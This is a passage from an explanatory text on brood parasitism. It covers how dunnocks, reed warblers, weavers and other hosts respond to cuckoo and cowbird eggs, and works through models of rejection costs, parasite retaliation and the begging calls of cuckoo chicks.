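The dunnock is the best-known acceptor among the common cuckoo's hosts. The cuckoo's egg looks nothing like the dunnock's, so the dunnock does not share the reed warbler's difficulty in recognising a good imitation. Cuckoos parasitise British dunnocks about as often as they parasitise hosts that have evolved rejection, yet Davies and Brooke found no rejection in their experiments. The cuckoos that use dunnocks have not evolved blue eggs like the dunnock's, presumably because hosts that accept any egg do not select for mimicry.

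If dunnocks are recent hosts, the arms race would hardly have begun, which would explain both why they accept cuckoo eggs and why those eggs don't resemble their own. But they must have been hosts for more than a few centuries. In Chaucer's *Parlement of Foules*, written in about 1380, the merlin accuses the cuckoo of murdering the hedge sparrow (an old name for the dunnock) that reared it.

About 320 dunnock generations separate Chaucer's poem from the experiments of the 1980s. On the assumptions of the toy calculation, if one dunnock in a thousand had rejected cuckoo eggs in Chaucer's time, about 11 per cent would have done so by the 1980s at 2 per cent parasitism, and nearly all would have at 6 per cent. Slow spread alone is therefore a weak explanation unless parasitism has usually been very rare. Dunnocks may still lack the genetic variation needed to evolve rejection, but this is hard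 to test because the only evidence for a missing mutation is that no bird shows its effect.

Davies proposed a test based on the ages of the cuckoo lines, which genetic differences between them would show without reference to how the hosts behave. If lag explains the differences between hosts, the youngest lines should have the least discriminating hosts and the worst mimicry. The line that uses dunnocks should then be among the youngest. If it were as old as the lines that use well-defended hosts, lag would be much less plausible.

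### Magpies that came to reject more eggs

If some hosts are evolving defences now, biologists should be able to observe rejection increasing. The common magpie in southern Spain seemed to be an example. Over nine years, great spotted cuckoos went from parasitising 40 per cent of magpie nests to 60 per cent, and magpies' rejection of badly matched model eggs rose by 28 per cent. In nests where cuckoos had laid naturally, rejection rose much more slowly, by about half a per cent a year.

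Common cuckoos began laying in the nests of azure-winged magpies in Japan more recently, within living memory, and parasitism then increased sharply. Over about a decade, researchers saw the magpies reject more eggs.

In both cases, parasitism came first and defence increased afterwards, as expected if defences lag behind parasitism. But the studies recorded the behaviour of whole populations and did not establish whether the birds' genes had changed. The same pattern would appear without any evolution if each magpie rejected more eggs when it saw more cuckoos.

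### Weavers on islands

Introductions of the village weaver, an African songbird, have provided a longer experiment. In Africa, diederik cuckoos parasitise its nests with eggs that resemble its own, and the weaver rejects many foreign eggs. People took weavers from West Africa to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola more than two centuries ago, and from southern Africa to Mauritius in 1886. Neither island has a parasite that imitates weaver eggs.

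Cruz and Wiley (1989), in *The decline of an adaptation in the absence of a presumed selection pressure*, tested weavers on Hispaniola between 1974 and 1982 and found that they accepted most foreign eggs. The birds seemed to have lost a defence they no longer needed. But observers had already recorded a new parasite, the shiny cowbird, on the island for the first time in 1972. It began to lay in weaver nests, and its eggs look unlike a weaver's.

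*Rapid increase of host defence against brood parasites in a recently parasitized area* (Robert and Sorci 1999) reports a repeat of the tests 16 years after the earlier ones. Weavers rejected 89.3 per cent of model cowbird eggs, up from 13.8 per cent. This looked like a lagging host evolving a defence very quickly.

Robert and Sorci doubted that genes alone could explain such a rapid change. They built a population model in which young birds always inherited rejection. The model matched the observed rise only if every other assumption also favoured the rejecters, including heavy parasitism and no disadvantage to rejecting eggs.

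The toy calculation leads to a similar conclusion. Sixteen years is about eight weaver generations. For rejecters to increase from 13.8 to 89.3 per cent in that time, they would have to leave about 60 per cent more young than acceptors in every generation. That would require cowbirds to parasitise nearly half of all nests and destroy the whole brood each time. Shiny cowbirds reduce weavers' breeding success, but they do not throw out the host's young as common cuckoos do.

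Part of the change may never have happened, because the two teams used different tests, as Lahti (2006) noticed in *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism*. Cruz and Wiley counted a weaver egg as different from the host's if only one of the two had spots, and its colour was close to the island's average. Robert and Sorci's different eggs contrasted with the host's in both colour and spotting, which made them easier to recognise.

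Lahti applied both methods to his own experiments on Hispaniola in 2001. The weavers rejected 15.0 per cent of different eggs by Cruz and Wiley's criteria (15.4 per cent in the earlier study) and 64.3 per cent by Robert and Sorci's (67.5 per cent in the earlier study). Birds tested in a single season thus produced both the "before" and the "after" result. The samples were small, at 20 and 28 eggs, but both rates were close to the earlier ones.

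This comparison used weaver eggs, not cowbird eggs, so it does not directly explain the jump from 13.8 to 89.3 per cent. In *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism*, Cruz, Prather and colleagues (2008) reported tests across a wide area of Hispaniola from 1999 to 2002. Weavers rejected 85.3 per cent of cowbird eggs overall, and more in areas where the team had seen cowbirds. Cruz and colleagues concluded that the weavers might never have lost their ability to reject eggs and might use it more where cowbirds live. Both scientists who had first reported that the defence was lost came to doubt that conclusion.

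Lahti's main experiment supports that doubt. He exchanged eggs in nearly 400 nests in The Gambia, South Africa, Hispaniola and Mauritius and checked which eggs the weavers removed, usually two days later. Island weavers rejected fewer eggs from their own populations than African weavers did, although the difference was clear only on Hispaniola. But eggs on the islands had become less distinctive, so a foreign egg there was often harder to recognise. Lahti therefore added eggs that differed more from the hosts' own, painting some on Hispaniola in colours common in Africa and carrying others from South Africa to Mauritius. When the foreign eggs differed equally from the hosts' own, island weavers were as likely to reject them as African weavers were.

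Recognition had therefore lasted for about 60 generations on Mauritius and more than 100 on Hispaniola without the cuckoo that had maintained it. The lag here is in the opposite direction, with a defence outlasting its use. This persistence also suggests that the ability barely reduces the number of young that weavers leave. If rejecters had left 5 per cent fewer young than acceptors in each generation, their share of the population would have fallen from 99 per cent to about 37 per cent after 100 generations. Lahti suggests that a bird with no foreign egg in its nest seldom uses the ability, so selection hardly acts on it. He removed the weavers' own eggs from 45 nests, marked them and put them back, and in 43 of those nests the birds rejected none of them.

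### Reed warblers as cuckoos declined

*Rapid decline of host defences in response to reduced cuckoo parasitism* (Brooke, Davies and Noble, 1998) reports a 12-year study of reed warblers at Wicken Fen in eastern England, where cuckoos were becoming rarer. Parasitism fell from between 22 and 26 per cent of nests in 1985 (published figures differ) to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–97. Over the same period, the share of nests at which warblers rejected a badly matched model egg fell from about 75 to 25 per cent.

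Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline*, extended the record to 2012, when cuckoos parasitised only 1 per cent of nests. Researchers used the same three kinds of model eggs in each period, two unlike a reed warbler's egg and one that resembled it. The warblers rejected 31 of 42 badly matched models in 1985–86, 32 of 126 in 1997 and 11 of 59 in 2012. They rarely rejected the well-matched model in any period, so the fall in rejections was not just a general decline in deserting or clearing out nests.

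Mobbing of cuckoos declined too. About 90 per cent of pairs mobbed a stuffed or wooden cuckoo at the start and 38 per cent at the end. Their response to sparrowhawks and to jays, which eat eggs and chicks, did not change, so the birds had relaxed their defences specifically against cuckoos.

Natural selection would have had to be very strong to produce the first part of this decline. Twelve years is about six generations, if reed warblers have the same generation time as village weavers. For inherited rejecters to fall from 75 to 25 per cent in that time, they would have to leave nearly 30 per cent fewer young than acceptors in every generation. Even with one generation a year, the figure would be 17 per cent. Davies estimates that a reed warbler prone to rejecting eggs loses only about a tenth of its young when no cuckoo has visited. Brooke and his colleagues reached the same conclusion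 with a fuller genetic model.

Birds arriving from elsewhere could change a population faster than selection can. Young reed warblers settle an average of about 47 kilometres from where they hatched, and many nearby sites have few cuckoos. But Thorogood and Davies point out that the warblers' defences varied as much with local risk in a single year as over the three decades. In 1985–86, warblers rejected only 1 of 25 well-matched model eggs when they had seen no cuckoo at the nest, but 9 of 23 when researchers had first shown them a model or stuffed cuckoo, a difference that genetic change cannot explain.

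Reed warblers also learn about cuckoos from each other. In *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, Davies and Welbergen let warblers watch neighbours mob either a model cuckoo or a harmless parrot. Those that watched an attack on a cuckoo then mobbed cuckoos, but not parrots, more on their own territory. Watching an attack on a parrot had no effect. Where cuckoos are scarce, fewer birds see a neighbour attack one, which may help explain why defences fell so far. By 1997, showing warblers a cuckoo at the nest no longer made them more likely to reject an egg.

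Biologists call such adjustment phenotypic flexibility, meaning that the same bird, with the same genes, behaves differently in different circumstances. The evidence for it at Wicken Fen is strong but indirect, because Thorogood and Davies did not test the same warblers repeatedly as the risk changed. Across all years, pairs were more likely to reject eggs if cuckoos were parasitising more nests in the days when the pair laid. Within 1985–86 alone, the relationship ran in the same direction but was too weak to rule out chance. Elsewhere in Europe, reed warbler populations with more parasitism also reject more eggs, and the relationship is about as steep as at Wicken Fen.

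### What flexible defences do to the lag view

Because hosts can adjust their rejection flexibly, the Spanish and Japanese magpies are much weaker evidence for evolutionary lag than they seemed. Their rejection rate rose with parasitism, just as the reed warblers' rate fell when parasitism declined. Unless researchers can show that the magpies' genes changed, the increase may only mean that the birds made more use of a defence they already had.

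It also casts doubt on the idea that a host with intermediate rejection is evolving towards rejecting every egg. At Wicken Fen, rejection among warblers was three times as common in 1985 as in 1997, when a quarter of them rejected. The 1997 rate alone could have been mistaken for an early stage in the spread of a defence. Wagtails and pipits in Iceland, where cuckoos do not breed, reject fewer eggs than those in Britain. Davies and Brooke first attributed this to genetic differences, but Davies later acknowledged that the Icelandic birds might have the same ability as British ones and no reason to use it.

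Local circumstances cannot explain every difference between hosts, though. Researchers tested the same 16 suitable host species in Britain and Norway, and the species that rejected eggs most often in one country tended to do so in the other. Species evidently differ in how readily they reject eggs, or in whether they can at all. A flexible defence must itself evolve, so a species could lag because it does not yet have one. Dunnocks might be an example, since they accept odd eggs even in a country where cuckoos regularly parasitise them.

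Adjusting defences to the local risk of parasitism is probably less useful to many cowbird hosts than to reed warblers. A female cuckoo usually concentrates on one host species in a habitat, so a reed warbler that sees cuckoos nearby has good reason to expect a cuckoo's egg. Cowbirds parasitise many species, so the number of cowbirds nearby is a weaker guide to the danger to any one host. Thorogood and Davies therefore expect cowbird hosts to adjust their defences less finely. This makes it harder to explain the difference between old and new cowbird hosts as short-term adjustment, unless the new hosts also meet fewer cowbirds.

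## The view that accepting a parasite can be the better choice

Reed warblers relax their defences where cuckoos are scarce. This suggests that rejecting eggs is risky, because a host that could remove foreign eggs without endangering its own would do best to reject them everywhere. On the equilibrium view, such risks mean that a bird that keeps a cuckoo's egg may already be doing the best it can. Its behaviour is at an evolutionary equilibrium if it does at least as well as the available alternatives, so that none of them can spread. The lag view implies instead that the bird would gain by rejecting the egg.

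Arnon Lotem, Hiroshi Nakamura and Amotz Zahavi developed the equilibrium view in the 1990s by asking what limits a bird's ability to tell eggs apart. In 1996, Nicholas Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik calculated how abundant cuckoos must be before a reed warbler gains by rejecting an egg that resembles its own.

### The reed warbler's break-even point

Davies calculates how many of its own eggs a pair has left. A pair that never rejects eggs keeps all four of its own if no cuckoo visits and loses them all if one does.

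A warbler that tries to reject a mimetic egg picks the wrong egg 30 per cent of the time, and the cuckoo then hatches and the pair loses everything. The other 70 per cent of the time, the warbler removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks an average of half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5 of its three remaining eggs. A rejecter therefore saves an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs.

Rejecters also make mistakes in nests that no cuckoo has visited. Davies and his colleagues assumed that this happens 30 per cent of the time as well, and observed that a mistaken warbler removes an average of 1.2 of its own eggs. Rejecters therefore keep an average of (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8) = 3.64 eggs in those nests.

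| | Own eggs left, no cuckoo egg | Own eggs left, cuckoo egg laid |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptor | 4 | 0 |
| Rejecter | 3.64 | 1.75 |

If cuckoos parasitise a share p of nests, an acceptor keeps 4(1 − p) eggs on average and a rejecter keeps 3.64(1 − p) + 1.75p. The two are equal when 0.36(1 − p) = 1.75p, so the critical parasitism rate is p = 0.36 ÷ 2.11, or about 17 per cent. Accepting is the better choice below this rate, and rejecting is better above it. The published figure is 19 per cent, which follows from rounding 3.64 down to 3.6 first.

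At the average British parasitism rate of 6 per cent, a host that rejected without error would do about 5 per cent better than acceptors, but one that makes these mistakes does about 6 per cent worse.

Most reed warblers accept good imitations. In the fens Davies studied, they kept 97 per cent of mimetic model eggs and 81 per cent of real cuckoo eggs. Cuckoos parasitised 22 per cent of nests there in 1985, slightly above the critical rate, but only 9 per cent in 1986. On the figures above, a rejecter would have gained about 3 per cent in the first year and lost about 5 per cent in the second.

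The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of mistakes in nests without a cuckoo egg. If that rate were 15 per cent instead of 30, the critical rate would fall to about 9 per cent.

More generally, if rejecting loses a host c eggs in a nest without a parasite and saves b eggs in a nest with one, rejecting is the better choice only when the parasitism rate is above c ÷ (b + c). Where parasites are rare, even a tiny c favours acceptance. Suppose a dunnock could save three eggs by removing a cuckoo's, and 2 per cent of nests were parasitised. Accepting would still be better if rejecters lost one egg of their own in every 15 unparasitised nests.

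Dunnocks would probably not make even that many mistakes, because the cuckoo's egg looks so different from their own. The village weavers that Lahti studied rejected any of their own eggs in only two of 45 nests. If they lost one egg in each of those nests, and rejecting a parasite's egg saved three, acceptance would be better only where parasites visited fewer than about 1.5 per cent of nests.

### Other costs of rejection

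Hosts learn what their own eggs look like. Lotem and his colleagues pointed out that a host with a cuckoo's egg in its first clutch may learn it as one of its own, and will then accept such eggs for life. This misimprinting may explain why young birds accept odd eggs more often than older ones. As long as cuckoos parasitise some first-time breeders, a few birds in each generation will become acceptors, so the population will never reach 100 per cent rejection. Misimprinting can account for a minority of acceptors, but not for a species in which nearly every bird accepts.

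Lotem and Nakamura also suggested that species whose eggs vary little within a clutch should reject more readily, because they run less risk of discarding their own. Rejection can therefore become more or less risky for a host as its eggs evolve, including through egg signatures that differ between females. An equilibrium lasts only until a less risky way of recognising eggs evolves.

Some cowbird hosts have bills too small to remove the parasite's thick-shelled egg, so they can only desert the nest or accept the egg. Accepting may be better if nest sites are scarce, if food becomes harder to find later in the season, or if the pair can still raise some of its own young alongside the cowbird chick.

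Michael and Lesley Brooker proposed a different explanation for the splendid fairywren in Australia, where a breeding season can last five months. Young fairywrens stay on their parents' territory until at least the following year, and the territory can hold only a limited number. Pairs that raise a first brood are therefore less likely to breed again that season. A pair that raises a cuckoo first has time to nest again and can finish the year with as many young as its neighbours. Davies objects that this explains why a cuckoo does fairywrens little harm, but not why they raise it.

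### How different an egg must be

The reed warbler calculation treats the rate of mistakes as fixed, but that rate depends on the host's acceptance threshold. The biologist Hudson Kern Reeve worked out in 1989 where the threshold should lie. In a simple form, the best threshold t satisfies

f(t) ÷ o(t) = [(1 − q) ÷ q] × [R ÷ A]

Here f(t) is the frequency of a difference of size t among foreign eggs, and o(t) is its frequency among the host's own. The share of eggs that are foreign is q. R is what the host loses by rejecting one of its own eggs, and A is what it loses by accepting a foreign one. The formula assumes that the more an egg differs from the host's usual type, the more likely it is to be foreign.

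Suppose a host loses one egg through a false rejection and three through a false acceptance. If one egg in 100 is foreign, the host should reject an egg only if its appearance is at least 99 × ⅓ = 33 times as common among foreign eggs as among the host's own. If one egg in ten is foreign, the figure falls to 3. The host should therefore reject more readily when parasites are more common or more harmful, and less readily when false rejections do more harm.

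The theory applies best to eggs that a host could confuse with its own. For an egg unlike any the host lays, o(t) is close to zero and the left-hand side is very large, so the host should reject it even when parasites are very rare. At Wicken Fen, however, rejection of badly matched eggs also fell as cuckoos declined. Perhaps the warblers looked at their clutches less carefully when they had seen no cuckoos, in which case the theory should also account for what a host loses by inspecting its eggs.

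### Hosts that respond to risk

If hosts adjust their threshold, a sign of danger should make them reject eggs that they would otherwise keep. Reed warblers did this when they saw a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. Davies reports that their rejection of mimetic model eggs rose from 3 per cent to 56 per cent, a larger increase than Thorogood and Davies later reported.

Even a 56 per cent rejection rate is lower than the simple calculation predicts. The critical rate is below 20 per cent, so a one-in-five chance of a cuckoo egg should have been enough for a warbler to reject, even though Davies notes that cuckoos sometimes inspect a nest without laying. The warblers that kept the model egg may have had more variable clutches, and so a greater risk of error, or may have judged the danger less accurately than the calculation assumes.

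Finding a foreign egg can make a host more likely to reject the next one. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested the grey bushchat, a common cuckoo host in south-western China. The birds rejected 93.3 per cent of plain white eggs from another species but only 5.56 per cent of blue model eggs. When bushchats that had just rejected a white egg received a blue one, they rejected it 54.5 per cent of the time. Because nearly all bushchats reject white eggs, this increase cannot be the result of testing only unusually discriminating birds. Li and colleagues interpret it as a stricter rejection threshold, but also suggest that the birds inspect their eggs more closely after finding a foreign one. Closer inspection could raise rejection even if the threshold stayed the same.

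Researchers need to know whether a bird recognises a foreign egg, as well as whether it removes the egg, to tell these possibilities apart. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, filmed Daurian redstarts in north-eastern China after adding a clay cuckoo egg to each of 96 nests. They took pecking at the model as a sign of recognition, because redstarts never pecked their own eggs. Females looked at the clutch about 15 times in the hour after the egg appeared, compared with nine in the hour before. Those that looked more often were more likely to peck the model, but no more likely to remove it.

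Seventy females pecked the model egg within two hours, and at least six of them still had it six days later. Zheng and colleagues give final outcomes for only 28 of the 70, so the exact proportion is unclear. Keeping a recognised egg must have been uncommon, though, because only nine females in the whole experiment kept the model. Five of the six that pecked and kept it laid blue eggs, like the cuckoo's. They may have suspected the egg without being sure enough to risk removing it.

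An earlier experiment on the same species, cited by Zheng and colleagues, found that redstarts that recognised a foreign egg always ejected it when the risk of parasitism was high, but half kept it when there was no risk. Since all these birds had recognised the egg, closer inspection alone cannot explain the difference. This is among the best evidence that a host can accept an egg it has recognised as foreign. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015), in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision of Rejection?*, likewise argue that a low risk of parasitism or a high cost of ejection can lead hosts to keep such eggs.

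Changes in a host's response do not always follow the risk of parasitism, though. In *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, Ye and Yang (2026) put white eggs into the nests of green-backed tits, a small Chinese songbird. The tits accepted all 16 while they were laying, then rejected 15 of them once they began to incubate. Cuckoos usually lay while the host is laying, so a bird responding to the risk should have done the opposite. Ye and Yang attribute the pattern to the tits' habit of covering their eggs with moss during laying, probably to hide them from predators, which prevents them from seeing the foreign egg until they uncover the clutch.

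Ye and Yang also list conflicting results from other hosts. Red-whiskered bulbuls reject more eggs during laying than during incubation, whereas warbling vireos reject about as many at both stages. Rufous-tailed scrub robins reject fewer eggs after cuckoos leave, but isabelline shrikes and European blackbirds show no seasonal change. In some species, such as the American robin, rejection seems to be under genetic control. Because only some hosts reject flexibly, results from one species cannot be generalized to all the others.

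### How rejection can stop spreading

Hosts respond to the parasitism rate, but rejection also affects how many parasites there are. Fugo Takasu and colleagues modelled this in 1993 by combining the spread of a gene for rejection with changes in the number of cuckoos.

At first no host rejects, and cuckoos multiply. Once parasitism passes the critical rate, rejecters leave more young than acceptors and become more common. Cuckoos then raise fewer young, and their numbers fall. If parasitism drops back to the critical rate, rejecters lose their advantage and stop spreading while many acceptors remain, and the population can settle as a mixture of the two. An intermediate rate of rejection can therefore be the end of the process, although on the lag view it looks like a defence that is still spreading.

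If rejection alone limited cuckoos, parasitism should settle near the critical rate. British reed warblers suffer parasitism at about a third of that rate, so something else probably keeps cuckoos scarce.

In 1998 Takasu extended the model to a parasite with many hosts, such as the brown-headed cowbird. The hosts that cowbirds use most, or harm most, evolve rejection first. Their rejection reduces the cowbird population, and parasitism of the remaining hosts may then become too rare for rejection to benefit them. Those hosts can go on accepting indefinitely.

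This would produce many acceptors, many rejecters and few species in between, which is the pattern among real cowbird hosts. Recent contact with cowbirds and a rapid spread of rejection would produce the same pattern, so it is not evidence for equilibrium over evolutionary lag, or the reverse. The models differ on the accepting species. In Takasu's model, cowbirds must parasitise these species too rarely for rejection to be beneficial.

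### Parasites that punish rejection

Rejecting an egg can harm the host through the parasite's response as well as through the host's own mistakes. Zahavi suggested in 1979 that a parasite might return to the nest and destroy the brood if its egg had gone. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis. In Kuznik (1997), *Bullies of the Bird World*, Zahavi summarises the parasite's position as "I am strong, and it is good for you to comply".

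Manuel Soler and colleagues tested the idea in southern Spain, where great spotted cuckoos parasitise magpie nests. During the 1990 to 1992 breeding seasons, they removed the cuckoo eggs from 29 nests and left them in 28 others. Sixteen of the 29 nests (55 per cent) were later destroyed, compared with 3 of the 28 (11 per cent). Another three of the 29 had partial damage that cuckoos seemed to have caused.

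The difference is striking, but the experiment did not control which animals could reach the nests. Robert Payne, a cuckoo specialist, told Kuznik that many people had spent a long time watching cuckoo nests without seeing such behaviour. Stephen Rothstein thought the results pointed in the right direction but were not overwhelming. A search in Israel found no similar behaviour in great spotted cuckoos.

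Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance of parasitic eggs*, designed a better-controlled test with prothonotary warblers in Illinois. They already had reason to suspect cowbirds of retaliating. When nest boxes stood on greased poles that ordinary predators could not climb, more than 95 per cent of nests succeeded, whether or not they contained a cowbird egg. In 2002 they removed cowbird eggs from 50 such nests for another study, and only 60 per cent of those nests succeeded.

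From 2003 to 2006 the researchers followed 182 nests, each belonging to a different pair. An entrance hole 44 millimetres wide admitted both warblers and cowbirds, and narrowing it to 32 millimetres kept cowbirds out. This let them remove a cowbird egg and then control whether the cowbird could come back.

| Cowbird egg | Could cowbirds enter during incubation? | Nests | Share that lost the clutch |
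|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers removed it | Yes | 46 | 56% |
| Researchers left it | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbirds laid none | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| Researchers removed it | No | 16 | 0% |
| Narrow hole prevented laying | No | 16 | 0% |

Removing the egg did not itself cause the losses, since none occurred when cowbirds could not return. The cowbirds also seemed to lose interest in nests they could no longer use, as 17 unparasitised nests with wide entrances all remained intact after the cowbirds stopped laying for the season. The evidence that cowbirds caused the losses is strong, although the researchers inferred this from these comparisons and did not film the birds at the nests.

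Nests from which researchers had removed the cowbird egg produced 60 per cent fewer warbler young than nests in which they had left it. Accepting the egg was therefore better for that nesting attempt, but the outcome over a whole season also depends on how well pairs do when they nest again. If the 56 per cent of pairs that lost their clutch after a removal all nested again and raised as many young as accepting pairs, the removal group would produce 40 + 56 = 96 per cent as many young as the accepting group. This calculation ignores second broods after a successful first. Hoover and Robinson followed only one manipulated nest per pair, so they could not measure the difference over a season. They found that cowbirds parasitised 17 of 20 replacement nests, which makes it unlikely that many of these pairs caught up.

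### Destroying a nest to make the host lay again

Cowbirds also destroyed a fifth of the nests in which they had never laid. These attacks can't be punishment, but they may give the parasite another chance to lay. In what biologists call farming, a female that finds a nest too late to use it can destroy the brood, and the owners may then build again and lay a clutch at a time that suits her.

The Illinois experiment distinguished farming from retaliation by comparing nests from which researchers had removed a cowbird egg with nests in which cowbirds had never laid. If cowbirds only farmed, they should have destroyed both kinds equally often. If they only retaliated, they should have left alone the nests in which they had never laid. Hoover and Robinson concluded that cowbirds do both.

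The gap between 56 and 20 per cent may overstate retaliation. A cowbird has found every nest she has laid in but may have missed some of the others, so she might destroy more of the nests she has laid in simply because she knows where they are. Either way, a warbler's nest is in more danger without a cowbird egg than with one.

Researchers have recently filmed farming, or something like it, in other parasites. *Farming Behavior by the Large Hawk‐Cuckoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes video of one of these cuckoos at the nest of a silver-eared mesia, a songbird of south-western China. The cuckoo threw out three well-grown chicks within ten seconds, and the mother abandoned the nest. At another nest, a hawk-cuckoo pulled out a week-old babbler, which crawled back and later fledged. Neither nest had contained a cuckoo egg while the researchers watched, so retaliation is an unlikely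 motive, and the cuckoos did not treat the chicks as food.

These films do not show that the attacker benefited, and the mesia is not a known host of this cuckoo in China. Pang and colleagues cite a more complete case, in which a common cuckoo removed the nestlings of a Daurian redstart, the redstart built again, and a cuckoo parasitised the new nest.

An old objection to the mafia hypothesis is that destroying a nest takes effort and does nothing for the egg that the host has already thrown out. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* describes a model in which retaliation evolves anyway, if hosts change their behaviour after an attack. A host that has lost a brood may then accept the next egg, which benefits the parasite's later young. But this flexibility is useful to hosts only if many parasites already retaliate, so it is unclear how flexibility and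 retaliation could begin together. Farming helps to answer the objection because the cowbird gains even if the host learns nothing, as long as a ruined nest quickly leads to a new clutch that she can parasitise.

In *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance of avian brood parasites*, Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016) modelled both farming and mafia behaviour. Hosts do better to accept when retaliation is likely, but in such models the advantage tends not to last. Retaliation spreads when many hosts reject. Once most hosts accept, parasites seldom have a rejection to punish, so checking old nests becomes wasted effort. As retaliation declines, rejection becomes safer again. A Max Planck Society account, *Host birds only tolerate parasitic cuckoo eggs in their nests when they fear retaliation* (2016), describes all the strategies as rising and falling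 in cycles.

### Acceptors that would gain by rejecting

Retaliation cannot explain why any host accepts a parasite that kills its whole brood. Suppose common cuckoos destroyed every nest from which a reed warbler had removed a cuckoo egg. The warbler would lose its clutch, but the cuckoo chick would have destroyed it anyway, and the warbler could nest again weeks earlier than if it had raised the chick. Davies points out that it would do better to try another nest. The same is true of the smallest cowbird hosts, such as Bell's vireo, which raise only the cowbird when parasitised. Accepting the parasite to avoid retaliation is the better choice only if a host can raise a good number of its own young alongside it, as magpies and prothonotary warblers can.

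Even among those hosts, retaliation may be rare. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, examined records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia from 1990 to 2012. Researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Nests that lost the cowbird egg were more likely to fledge juncos, and did about as well as the 1,539 nests that cowbirds had not parasitised. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept the egg fledged any juncos. In an earlier study, 75 per cent of the young juncos in parasitised nests had fledged, so the harm from accepting a cowbird egg can vary greatly within one species.

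The removals were not part of a planned experiment, and there was no comparison group in which researchers took a junco egg instead. But disturbance should have made nests fail more often, not less. The records also contain six apparent cowbird attacks, some at nests where no one had removed an egg. Turner and colleagues suggest that retaliation may be a local habit or limited to a few females. If it were widespread, it would be hard to explain how American robins and grey catbirds came to throw out cowbird eggs regularly.

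Rothstein objected more broadly to the equilibrium view, arguing that many cowbird hosts would clearly raise more young if they rejected cowbird eggs, even after allowing for every likely harm from doing so. Hosts should rarely remove their own eggs by mistake when the cowbird's egg looks nothing like theirs, and parasitism is often heavy. Takasu's model does not explain acceptance where parasitism is already above the critical rate. Some of these hosts might accept because their bills are too small to remove the egg, and a few more because cowbirds retaliate, but someone would have to measure these effects in each species.

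The junco records come close to such a measurement, because the researchers removed the cowbird eggs themselves. The records show that a junco would gain from having the egg removed, but not how much it would lose by sometimes rejecting its own speckled eggs, which resemble a cowbird's. Cowbirds reached the site only in the 1960s, so juncos there may accept the eggs because they have had little time to evolve a better response.

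## What parasitic chicks do to make parents feed them

Even if a host keeps the cuckoo's egg, the chick has to get enough food. Reed warblers will feed a strange chick, but they do not bring every chick the same amount. A cuckoo chick needs its two host parents to bring it as much food as they would normally divide among four young.

A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler nest could get its foster parents to feed it by using a supernormal stimulus, such as a mouth or a call that draws more food than any warbler brood can. Or it could imitate the signals of an ordinary brood, so that the parents respond as if they were feeding one. Parents should bring more food to a chick with a supernormal stimulus than to their own healthy young, but about the same amount to a chick that imitates a brood. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo at about the same rate as four of their own chicks, although they have to keep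 this up for longer.

### What the parents see and hear

In 1996 Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nicholas Davies began investigating whether cuckoo chicks have a special trick or exploit the signals that warbler chicks already use. Kilner described the work to Sridhar (2017) in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*. The team measured how chicks' begging changed with their need for food, taking some of the measurements in a shed at Wicken Fen. They also sat beside nests to count feeding trips and changed the number of chicks in some nests.

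They found that reed warbler parents combine two cues, the total area of open mouth (the gape) that they see and the rate of calling that they hear. Written as a simple sum, the feeding rule is

F = a + bG + cC

Here F is the number of feeding trips per hour, G is the total gape area and C is the number of calls per second. The constants b and c are positive, so parents make more feeding trips when they see a larger gape area or hear more calls per second.

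The two cues together are a better guide to the brood's need than either alone. A large area of open mouth may belong to many small chicks or to a few older ones, and calling helps show how much food they need. The study could not establish whether parents bring exactly as much as their chicks demand, because its equation relating need to begging used different units from its equation relating begging to feeding. Kilner told Sridhar that she still saw no way to solve this problem.

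Under this rule, a lone cuckoo is at a disadvantage because it can show only one mouth. It needs to call more (a higher C) to make up for its smaller gape area (a lower G).

### Thrush chicks and loudspeakers

Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, tested whether a cuckoo's size alone would get it enough food. They replaced each reed warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same weight as a cuckoo. The warblers brought these chicks less food than they brought a cuckoo, and about as much as they would bring to one chick of their own.

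The chicks differed greatly in how fast they called.

| In the nest | Calls per second | Food the warblers brought |
|---|---|---|
| One reed warbler chick | About 0.3 | A single chick's supply |
| A brood of reed warblers | Up to about 3.6 | A brood's supply |
| One common cuckoo | About 5.6 | About the same as for a brood |
| One blackbird or song thrush | About 1 | About the same as for one warbler chick |

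Each of the cuckoo's calls resembles the call of one warbler chick, so it is the rate that gives the impression of a brood.

The researchers then put a loudspeaker beside the nest and played recorded cuckoo calls whenever a lone blackbird or thrush chick begged. The warblers fed the chick as much as they would have fed a cuckoo. Recordings of a reed warbler brood had the same effect, which suggests that cuckoo calls are no more effective than those of a brood.

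Davies and his colleagues played recordings at nests that held ordinary warbler broods to test whether any recording would make the parents bring more food. The parents brought more when they heard the calls of a cuckoo or a whole brood, but not when they heard those of a single warbler chick.

These experiments also show that the cuckoo does not need its red mouth to get a full supply of food. Blackbird and thrush chicks have yellow mouths, and the warblers fed them as much as they fed a cuckoo chick once they heard the right calls.

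### Why the cuckoo gets only a brood's food

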